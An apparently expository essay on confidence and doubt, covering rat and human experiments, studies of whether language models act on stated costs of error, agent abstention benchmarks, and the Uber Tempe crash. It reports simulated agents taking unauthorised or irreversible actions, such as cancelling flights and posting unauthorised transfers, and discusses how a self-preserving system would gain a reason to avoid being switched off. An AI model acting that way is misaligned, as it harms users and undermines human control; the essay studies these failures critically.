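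Their own experiment deals with this problem better. They silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats with a drug on some days, and injected salt water or nothing on others. On drug days, the rats chose as accurately and waited as long, on average, as on the other days. But they gave up sooner when they were right and waited longer when they were wrong, so their waiting times were much less useful for telling correct choices from errors.

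The most likely explanation is that confidence had less influence on how long the rats waited. A change in their threshold wouldn't alter the average gap between waits after correct and wrong choices, because changing κ in the waiting formula makes every wait longer or shorter by the same amount. Making the waits more random wouldn't alter the average gap either.

Four rats is a small group, but the effect was quite specific to the target area. In three other rats, the drug went in too far to the side and changed neither accuracy nor waiting. In two more, it reached an area that processes smell, and the rats became less accurate. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that inhibiting two other brain regions had separable effects on waiting, so the orbitofrontal cortex probably isn't the only region involved.

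Lak and colleagues think the orbitofrontal cortex probably receives confidence information from elsewhere in the brain rather than computing it, but they don't know. If they are right, a rat with this area silenced might still have the information somewhere in its brain but be unable to use it to decide how long to wait. The rat would then be like a chatbot with an accurate confidence score that the system doesn't use.

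This is good evidence that uncertainty can affect behaviour without being part of the process that produces the first answer. The rat's uncertainty is built in, but it acts through a second decision that experimenters can disrupt separately. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues also found that the confidence signal in orbitofrontal cortex is general across senses and behaviours, which makes it rather like a score that several decision rules can share.

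### When people look again

People can say how confident they are. But they are usually more confident when they are more accurate, so it is hard to tell whether confidence or accuracy affects what they do next.

In 2018, Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung asked people to judge the average colour of a group of shapes. They made the task harder either by moving the average closer to the boundary between the two possible answers or by making the shapes' colours more varied. They adjusted the two conditions so that people were equally accurate in both, but people were less confident when the colours varied more and asked for another look more often.

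In a similar task, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* found that people asked to look again more often in conditions where their confidence was lower, even after allowing for accuracy, response time and colour variation (p = 0.003). The confidence ratings came from trials where people couldn't ask to look again. The effect of colour variation was no longer statistically significant, but it came close (p = 0.069), so people may still want a second look at varied colours however confident they are.

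Confidence can also stop people from seeking information when they should. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people tried to diagnose diseases after learning nothing, a little, or more about them. Those who had learned a little asked for further information 15 percentage points less often than those who had learned nothing, and 22 points less often than those who had learned more.

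Two people who are equally unsure may have different thresholds for seeking more evidence. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* describes a task in which people stated their confidence and could then give up points to see clearer evidence. More dogmatic people chose to see it less often when they were uncertain.

### Where confidence comes from

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several accounts of how the brain produces confidence. In a first-order account, the choice and the confidence come from the same internal evidence. Suppose someone judges whether dots are moving left or right from a noisy internal reading, where a positive value favors right and a negative value favors left. The reading averages +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Someone with a reading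 of +0.5 will say "right" and should be 73% confident.

With two equally likely options, this person can never be less than 50% confident in their answer, because if the evidence had favoured "left", they would have said "left". Yet people often notice almost immediately that they have pressed the wrong button.

One explanation is that more evidence arrives after the choice. If the person who said "right" then gets an equally noisy reading of −1.5, their confidence in that choice should fall from 73% to 12%.

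Fleming and Daw propose a more general explanation, the second-order account, in which choice and confidence use different but related evidence. People judge their own choices much as they would judge someone else's, and treat the choice itself as a clue. Suppose the evidence used for confidence has a value of −0.5, which alone makes "right" only 27% likely. If the part of the brain that made the choice is correct 84% of the time, and its errors are independent, its choice of "right" raises the probability to 66%. If the value were −1.5, the probability after the same choice would be 21%, and the person would suspect a mistake.

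*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* supports this idea with two experiments in which people judged their own performance more accurately when they had information about their actions.

The pattern in the rats' waiting times can't be used to decide which account is right, because Fleming and Daw find that all of these models can produce it. The silencing experiment is harder to explain if the choice and the waiting use exactly the same signal. But a first-order account could still explain it if the brain computes choice and confidence together and then passes the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex, as Lak and colleagues suspect.

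The difference affects how well a confidence score can catch mistakes. A score based on the same evidence as the answer can show that the answer is uncertain, but the system needs later evidence or a separate check to favour a different one.

### Whether the doubter must bear the cost

The rats in these experiments were thirsty and the monkeys were working for a drink, so perhaps doubt changes an animal's behaviour only because the animal itself suffers when it is wrong. An AI system loses nothing by making a mistake, so on this view it can represent doubt but has no reason to act on it.

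The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) provide some support for this argument in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They point out that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that in an unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation, as living things do. Living things survive through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as body temperature within a safe range. Under Man and Damasio's proposal, a robot able to sense danger to itself would have to develop feelings to guide it towards survival, according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*.

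Man and Damasio are mainly interested in feelings and intelligence, so the argument about doubt goes further than their proposal. It also doesn't separate whether a machine minds being wrong from whether its doubt changes what it does. We can answer the second question by looking at systems that face the consequences of error in different ways.

| Kind of cost | Example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
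| Borne by the system | A thirsty rat wastes time at the wrong port | The system's own needs |
| Imposed in training | A network earns less reward for wrong choices | More training |
| Stated in an instruction | A user says that a wrong answer loses ten points | A new instruction |
| Coded in a rule | A program blocks answers below 91% confidence | Someone editing the program |

An artificial network with no needs can learn to opt out sensibly, so the first kind is not the only one that can change behaviour. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a network trained on Kiani and Shadlen's task that chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief, as the monkeys did. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes another network, trained through rewards on a similar opt-out task, that represented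 choice and confidence together in a way that resembled the neurons in LIP.

Even if the reward gives the network something to lose during training, engineers can freeze all its connections afterwards, so that nothing it does can affect it any more. It will still opt out of the difficult trials, because the reward has already shaped how it responds to weak evidence.

A penalty written into a rule can also change behaviour, even in a system with no interests, as when the blocking program withholds doubtful answers. A penalty stated in an instruction works only if the system understands and uses it, and a language model may not have learned to do so.

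Having something to lose isn't enough to make confidence guide behavior, either. When Lak and colleagues silenced rats' orbitofrontal cortex, the rats were still thirsty and still wasted time by waiting at the wrong port, but their confidence had less effect on what they did.

A functionalist would expect this, because functionalism defines a mental state by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. A state plays the role of doubt if it becomes stronger when the evidence is weak and makes a system check or abstain more when errors are more serious. Kepecs and colleagues concluded that confidence needs only "relatively simple operations", though earlier researchers had suggested that it requires conscious awareness.

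This is a convincing reply about behaviour. It doesn't show that the system feels unsure or cares about being wrong. Someone who thinks real doubt must include those things can still say the network only imitates doubt. But a patient asking about two medicines needs the system to check when it should, whether or not it feels anything.

A better argument for giving a system needs of its own is that a rule covers only the mistakes its author thought of. An animal that wants to stay alive has a reason to be careful around dangers it has never met, so a homeostatic robot might handle new situations more cautiously than one with a fixed list of penalties.

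However, the robot's caution would be about harm to itself. A medical chatbot that cared about its own survival would have no reason to avoid poisoning a patient unless its designers made its survival depend on the patient's. The designers would then be deciding how much an error matters, as they would if they wrote it into a rule.

Self-preservation would also give a system a reason to avoid being switched off. In the first off-switch example from the previous section, waiting for the human was worth 0.40 more than acting at once, but only because the robot lost nothing by being switched off. If it counted each shutdown as a loss of more than about 1.3, it would do better to act at once.

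## Whether language models respond to the cost of error

People taking an exam guess more freely when wrong answers carry no penalty than when each one loses ten marks. To test whether language models do the same, researchers have stated the penalty in the prompt. When a wrong answer loses 100 times as much as a right one gains, a model should answer only if it is at least about 99% sure, so it should nearly always abstain on hard questions.

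### Penalties written into the prompt

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* describes a test called RiskEval, which gave ten models questions of very different difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions that most of these models usually got wrong, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K has school maths problems. The experimenters told the models that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses λ points and "ABSTAIN" scores 0. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 but never told the models how confident they needed to be before answering, so each model had to work that out for itself.

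Raising the penalty for wrong answers made almost no difference to how often the models abstained. Their verbal confidence also stayed level, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well at every penalty. The models therefore had much the same information about which answers were likely to be right, but they didn't require more confidence before answering when the penalty was higher.

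The paper compares a model's decisions with its stated confidence using two measures, policy consistency and normalised regret. Suppose a model answers a question at 67% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 10. At that confidence, answering has an expected value of 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63, while abstaining is worth 0. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the threshold rule, and this answer breaks the rule. Its regret is the expected loss of 2.63 points. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalised regret of 0.24, which is also the gap between the model's 67% confidence and the 91% needed to answer. If λ were 1, the same answer would match the rule and have no regret.

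A very overconfident model can do well on both measures, because they are calculated from its stated confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. Normalised utility avoids this problem by using the average score the model actually earned, divided by 1 + λ. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. For the last column, the experimenters ignored the model's own choice to answer or abstain and applied the threshold formula to its stated confidence.

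| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Normalised utility, model decides | Normalised utility, external rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
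| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking has the lowest regret in the table and also the lowest utility. Half of its decisions broke the threshold rule, but in those cases its stated confidence was on average only about 5 percentage points from the threshold. However, most of its answers were wrong.

The external rule improved all ten models' scores on this exam, which is good evidence that their stated confidence contained information they weren't using. But even with the rule, all ten scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. With calibrated confidence, this couldn't happen on average, because the rule allows an answer only when the expected gain is positive. The models were so overconfident that many wrong answers still passed a threshold of 91% or more. Correcting their confidence before applying the rule would have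 improved their scores further.

On GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5-mini was much better calibrated, the rule raised its normalised utility from −0.181 to 0.007 at the same penalties. That final value is small, but even a perfect score would give a utility of only 0.09 when λ = 10, and less at higher penalties.

The external rule can also lower a model's score. On the school maths problems, GPT-5-nano was right about 97% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged only 81%. Its policy consistency at high penalties was 2%, which would normally suggest poor decisions. Yet its own decisions scored slightly higher (0.005) than those the rule made from its stated confidence (0.002). A mismatch between confidence and action can therefore mean that the stated confidence is wrong.

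One possible explanation for the main result is that the models didn't realise they were supposed to use their confidence. The experimenters tested this by telling the models to use it when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low, but this changed almost nothing.

However, both versions of the prompt also told the model to give its best answer and state its confidence. A model could reasonably take that as a request to answer, and it may have settled on an answer before stating the confidence it was supposed to use. Asking for the confidence first, or asking only whether to answer, would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

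### Bets, searches and challenges

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that ordinary question-answering tests can't reveal a mismatch between belief and action, because the stated belief and the scored answer come through the same channel. To detect a mismatch, experimenters need to ask the model for a belief and then, separately, give it a task in which it can act on that belief.

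Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first experiment, the models gave probabilities for questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after their training data ended. They then received $100 of imaginary money, saw the market's probability, and placed bets. They were told to maximise the expected value of either their money or its logarithm, which favours smaller bets.

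Before this, the models bet on a fair coin that the market priced as if heads had a 25% or 75% chance. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, so they could do the arithmetic. On the real questions, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated belief favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side. Each model mostly picked the same sides whichever goal it had, so the choices weren't random.

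Some of this may be the common betting mistake of backing the likelier outcome whatever the odds. If you think an event is 70% likely and the market's probability is 85%, you should bet against it, even though you expect it to happen. The coin toss wouldn't reveal this mistake because heads and tails are equally likely. The models might also have sensibly moved towards the market's probability after seeing it. That could explain bets that were too small, but not bets on the wrong side, unless the models moved past the market's probability.

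In the second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told the models to use it only if they were unsure. Since people can disagree about what counts as unsure, Pal and colleagues didn't set a threshold. They scored each model from −1 to +1 on whether it searched more often when its confidence was lower. Most models did to some extent, but Mistral's verbal confidence and Llama's internal confidence had almost no relation to when they searched.

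The third experiment tested whether a model changed its answer after being told it was wrong. A consistent model should change its answer more often when it is less confident. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best on this test, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

Across the experiments, a model's consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with its calibration and 0.51 with its task performance. Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the low correlation with calibration makes sense, since a model can be well calibrated without using its confidence for anything.

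Pal and colleagues also found that wording could help. In the third experiment, asking the open models to state a percentage after their first answer raised one measure of consistency by 0.19. That percentage was already in the conversation when the model had to decide whether to give way. In RiskEval, by contrast, the prompt asked for the answer and the number together.

Todasco (2025) reports a more encouraging result in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a pilot study in which three models bet imaginary coins on whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were correct about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets under 1,000. This shows that a model's bets can be a good guide to what is likely. It doesn't show that they would agree with a probability the model gave elsewhere, because the study used bet size as the measure of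 confidence and had no earlier statement to compare it with.

### Testing decisions without knowing the costs

A model can put a patient's chance of heart disease at 30% and still diagnose heart disease without being inconsistent, if it treats missing the disease as much worse than a false alarm. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decisions could come from its stated beliefs, without assuming how much weight the model gives each error.

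The first of their two conditions is that the stated probability must reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affects the decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, diagnoses 20 of them, and leaves the other 80 undiagnosed. If 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 80 have the disease, then 30% was right on average, but the patients the model diagnosed were more likely to have the disease than the others, even though it gave them all the same probability. No set of fixed costs can explain this difference, because the costs and the stated probability are the same for all 100 patients.

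The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are better when the patient has the disease. The shift can be gradual and noisy, since a reasonable decision maker may not always make the same choice in the same situation. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's behaviour meets both conditions, some decision maker who really holds the stated beliefs and roughly maximises utility would behave the same way.

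They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model setting and disease failed the first condition, and correcting the stated probabilities for miscalibration didn't fix this. The models did better on the second condition. Their choices clearly shifted as they should in nine combinations, the evidence was compatible with this in six, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the condition.

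The failures were small for the better models. Knowing GPT-5's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% with high reasoning and 6% with minimal reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. These reductions are direct evidence that a decision rule inside the model can use information that the stated probability leaves out. But for the strongest models tested, an external rule using only the stated probability would have lost little information.

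A model can also pass both tests while ignoring what it has been told about how bad each error is. Suppose a doctor says that missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but the model always treats the two errors as equally bad. Its decisions could follow perfectly from its stated beliefs and still be wrong given the doctor's priorities.

### Models that follow the stated costs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models act according to the costs of error they are given, and found that the strongest models nearly do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do.

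Twelve of the prompts covered four decisions, each described in three equivalent ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 10%. Another said that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy person, which implies the same threshold. A third offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. The other three decisions had thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33%.

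Smolin and Wilder estimated a single probability for each case from the model's various answers, rather than treating any one answer as its true belief. They then found the model's threshold, the probability at which it was equally likely to act or not. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plot, had thresholds closest to the instructed ones in all three versions. Weaker models followed the instructions less well, and their thresholds also depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk described differently.

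The stated probabilities also predicted well what the strongest models would do. For the best ones, the answer to "how likely is this?" alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder could get from all the other answers together.

These results seem to conflict with RiskEval, but the tasks differed. All the thresholds here were below 50%, so responding to the cost of error meant acting on a small chance, whereas in RiskEval it meant withholding an answer. The first may be much easier for a model trained to be helpful.

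*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a decision can go wrong. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a disease, missing it counts as a loss of 4, and screening a healthy person counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.7 with screening and 1.2 without, so not screening adds 0.5. If the model's stated probability is 10% and it doesn't screen, the whole added loss comes from its belief, because not screening would be right at 10%. If its stated probability is 30% and it still doesn't screen, the whole added loss comes from failing to act on that belief. If its stated probability is 10% but it screens anyway, the two errors cancel, and the decision is better than the one its stated belief supports.

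To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases with yes-or-no features and known outcomes, followed by a new case. They asked for the probability of the outcome and, separately, for decisions under nine sets of costs. With one feature or none, GPT-5.5 made perfect decisions at a medium reasoning setting, as did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high one. With three features, models that had managed the simple problems began to lose utility, and with five they lost more, mainly because their probabilities were wrong.

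GPT-5.5 did much worse with reasoning switched off. This time the main problem was that it failed to act on its own stated belief, even with one feature or none. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, so that it only had to choose an action, it still chose wrongly 10–13% of the time without reasoning. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose correctly.

Sun and colleagues also describe another 2026 paper, in which Yamin and others estimate a model's own preferences from its beliefs and decisions. They found that models tend to rely on those preferences instead of the user's. A model could therefore understand the stated costs of error and still give them too little weight.

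### Agents that can do damage

An AI agent's instructions usually don't state a penalty for mistakes, so the agent has to infer from the task that cancelling a flight is harder to undo than looking one up. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 17 models and simulated environments with tools for actions such as sending email or moving money.

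The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task has a single change that makes doing so wrong, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

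On average, the models got 45.7% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The models did the right thing on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but on only 59.1% of those where they should stop.

In half of the pairs, the task was to change something in the agent's environment, and in the rest it was only to provide information. The agents were no more careful when they could change something. When they should have stopped, they did so 58.5% of the time on tasks that involved a change and 61.8% on tasks that didn't. Their written responses were refusals in 63% of the first group and 62% of the second.

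This is weaker evidence than RiskEval about how models respond to the consequences of error, because the two groups contained different tasks, which may also have differed in difficulty. Agents should have stopped in both groups, so a perfect agent would show no difference either. But these agents were far from perfect, and if they had weighed the consequences, they would probably have made fewer mistakes where mistakes did more damage.

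The order of an agent's actions matters too. Seven models left the user without a flight because they cancelled it before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million in a simulated bank, and failed only because the account didn't have enough money. An agent that expresses doubt after an irreversible step may seem careful in its final message, but the doubt comes too late to change what it did.

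Liu and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so a failure could mean that the agent missed the problem or that it noticed and carried on. When the problem appeared only during the task, the agent already had the relevant tool result in its context in 74% of failures. Missing information can't explain those failures, but the agent may not have recognised the result as a warning. In some failures, the agent clearly did recognise the problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool they needed for verification was missing, but still posted unauthorised $500 transfers.

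### Why the results differ

| Study | How the model learns the cost | What it is unsure about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* | A penalty in points | Its own answer | Abstention hardly changes |
| Pal and colleagues (betting) | Market odds | Future events | Many bets on the wrong side |
| Smolin and Wilder | A threshold, relative costs or a bet | A patient, player or experiment | Strongest models come close to the instructed threshold |
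| Sun and colleagues | The loss from each error | A new case in a table of data | Perfect on simple problems with reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | From the situation | Whether to carry out a task | No more restraint when actions change something |

The RiskEval results are compatible with earlier evidence that GPT-4o declined fewer questions when it was more confident, because a model with a fixed confidence threshold would produce both. For example, a model might answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, whatever the penalty for error. Lowering its confidence from 67% to 40% would make it abstain, so its uncertainty is part of how it decides, but raising the penalty λ from 1 to 100 would not change its decisions. A 50% threshold is right when λ = 1 but far too low when λ = 100. To behave carefully, a model must therefore take into account the penalty for error as well as its own uncertainty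 when it decides whether to answer.

One explanation for why the threshold doesn't move is that models can't turn a penalty into a threshold. Smolin and Wilder's experiment is the best test of this, because it gave models the same decision both as a threshold and as relative costs. Weaker models treated the two differently, but the strongest were close to the right threshold with both. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning before deciding makes the conversion much easier. Neither study tested this on RiskEval's questions, which could be done by adding "answer only if you are at least 91% confident" to the prompt.

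Difficulty with the conversion probably isn't the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Flash made perfect decisions on Sun and colleagues' simple problems, but in RiskEval it followed its own stated confidence in only 40% of decisions on Humanity's Last Exam when penalties were high. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the model may have reasoned less in RiskEval. But the tasks also called for different kinds of probability. The model could calculate the probability from the data in Sun and colleagues' problems, whereas in RiskEval it had to judge its own answer and then decide whether to withhold it.

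The format of the answer seems to matter less. RiskEval found too little abstention both on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice, and on Humanity's Last Exam. But the two benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, and none of these studies gave a model the same questions in both formats. Multiple choice also changes the best decision a little. A blind guess among four options is worth 0.25 − 0.75λ, so guessing is sensible when λ is below a third.

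Another explanation is that the model doesn't act on its verbal confidence. RiskEval measured only verbal confidence, and the paper acknowledges that the model's internal confidence might fit its decisions better. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the stated number reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone has checked it for that task.

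But a better measure of confidence wouldn't justify the choices of the models in RiskEval. If a model's internal confidence were lower than its stated confidence, it would have had even more reason to abstain, and if it were higher, the model would have been even more overconfident on the hardest questions. Either way, raising the penalty 1,000-fold should have made the model abstain more often on questions where it had any real doubt.

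A model's belief can also change between reporting it and acting. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Many experiments ask for the belief in one conversation and the decision in another, so some of the apparent inconsistency comes from comparing two different lines of reasoning. Stated probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. This could explain some of what Pal and colleagues found, but not RiskEval's result, because in RiskEval the model gave its confidence and its answer in the same response.

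The remaining explanation is that training has given models a strong habit of answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* favours this view because the extra instruction had so little effect. It also fits the agents' results, since they were much better at acting than at stopping. It is hard to test from a model's behaviour alone, because a model with a habit of answering would look the same as one that gives little weight to the user's penalties. Changing the training is a more direct test, and Sun and colleagues trained models to make better decisions under stated costs.

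Stronger models generally do better when a prompt spells out a choice between two actions and its costs. RiskEval mostly used smaller or cheaper models, such as GPT-5-mini (August 2025), so it can't show how the largest models of that time would have behaved. Smolin and Wilder tested the newest models in any of these studies, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but didn't give them the option of withholding an answer.

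In Liu and colleagues' test, more capable models didn't reliably show more restraint. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at stopping. GPT-5.5 made perfect decisions on Sun and colleagues' simple problems but got only 52.5% of Liu and colleagues' pairs right.

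## How uncertainty is lost between components and users

In many AI systems, one component produces an uncertain result and another acts on it. For example, one program labels the objects in front of a car and another decides when to brake, or one language model runs a search and another writes the answer. A good confidence score can't make such a system careful if the score isn't passed on, or if the component or person that receives it can't use it.

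### Combining uncertain steps

Engineers have a standard rule for how uncertain inputs affect a result. If a program calculates y from two inputs with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then approximately

σ_y² = (a₁σ₁)² + (a₂σ₂)² + 2ρ(a₁σ₁)(a₂σ₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are how much y changes for each unit of change in the inputs, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from −1 to 1.

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a junction and moving at 20 metres per second, so it should arrive in 2 seconds. The standard deviation is 2 metres for the distance and 1 metre per second for the speed, and each alone would make the arrival time uncertain by about 0.1 seconds. If the errors are independent, together they make it uncertain by 0.14 seconds. If the sensors always overestimate both by the same percentage, the errors cancel and the arrival time is almost exact. If one estimate is always too high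 when the other is too low, the uncertainty is 0.2 seconds. The standard deviations of the inputs are the same in all three cases, so calculating the uncertainty in the arrival time also requires the correlation between the errors.

Confidence scores have the same problem. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, and the task fails if any step is wrong. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of success. If they always coincide, perhaps because every step relies on the same reading of the user's request, the chance is 95%. If they never coincide, it is 50%. If the agent should proceed only when its chance of success is at least 80%, it should go ahead when the errors always coincide and stop when they are independent, even though the ten scores are the same and calibrated in both cases.

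Multiplying the scores gives the correct probability that every step is right, even when errors are correlated, if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. But a component can only supply such a score if it has information about the earlier steps and the assumptions behind them. Reed's tags on every item of data would need similar information, since two readings from one faulty sensor will usually be wrong together.

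Correlated errors also make checks less useful. If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and a checker lets through one in twenty of those errors, only 0.25% of answers are both wrong and approved. If the checker is a copy of the model and makes the same mistakes, the figure could still be 5%.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Full braking at any time in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her.

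The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go. The prediction depended partly on the label, since a vehicle in a lane will probably continue along it, and partly on the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already seen it). But whenever the label changed, the software ignored the history and treated the object as new. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was.

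| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
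| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road, but none of these predictions showed her crossing. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than the software's limit of about 0.7 g. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, so the software delayed emergency braking for one second. This gave it time to check the danger and the human operator time to take over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the car began to slow gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming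 a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The NTSB's description of how the software labelled objects and predicted their paths mentions no confidence score, so there may have been none for the car to ignore. The path predictor did lose the record of where Herzberg had been, which could have shown that she was moving across the road however the software labelled her. The changing labels were also a sign that the software couldn't tell what she was, but nothing the NTSB describes used them as one. The software labelled an object it couldn't identify as "other", and then made the definite prediction that the object wouldn't move.

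A better estimate of the danger wouldn't have been enough either. The software had correctly predicted an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but its braking rule still delayed braking.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and phase out the one-second delay. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own assessment of several changes together, so we can't tell from it how much difference keeping the tracking history made. The NTSB also criticized decisions outside this software. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and, about five months before the crash, had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

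### Passing on more than the best guess

A year before the crash, Rowan McAllister, Yarin Gal and others had proposed a different design in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). The parts of a driving system that perceive, predict and plan would each pass on a range of possibilities with probabilities, and the next part would take the whole range into account. The researchers favour Bayesian deep learning, which represents uncertainty about what a neural network has learned as well as noise in its input.

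Suppose a self-driving car's perception system assigns a 70% chance that an object is a parked vehicle, 20% that it is a bicycle in the next lane, and 10% that it is a pedestrian stepping into the road. If it passes on only the most likely label, the planner receives "vehicle" and drives on. With all three probabilities, the planner can take into account the 10% chance of hitting someone. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the chance of doing so is above about 0.1%.

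However, a car with a threshold of 0.1% might brake for half the objects on the street. It can avoid this only if its small probabilities are accurate, and engineers need many thousands of similar cases to tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. McAllister and others make a good design argument for passing on uncertainty, but they don't test it in a complete car. Uber's worry about false alarms would also apply to the car they propose.

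Language-model agents lose uncertainty in a similar way, which Shi and colleagues call confidence laundering. Suppose an agent is choosing between three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the same query either way, so the next component can't distinguish the two cases. That component can still check whether the search results look reliable, but in the second case it receives no sign that the other two queries were almost as good and worth trying.

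Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, tested a way to pass on more information. They split each question between a "source" and a "receiver", using the same language model for both. In a yes-or-no reading task, for example, the source read the first third of a passage and the receiver got the rest in two parts. The source passed on each possible answer with its probability and 64 numbers summarising the model's activations for that answer. As the receiver's evidence arrived, a small trained network revised the numbers and the probabilities.

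In one statistics question, the source gave 92% to answer D and 5% to B, the correct answer. B rose to 77% after a worked solution arrived and to 87% after a check of that solution. If the source had passed on only "D, 92%", the receiver wouldn't have known that B was the main alternative. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that the method usually works.

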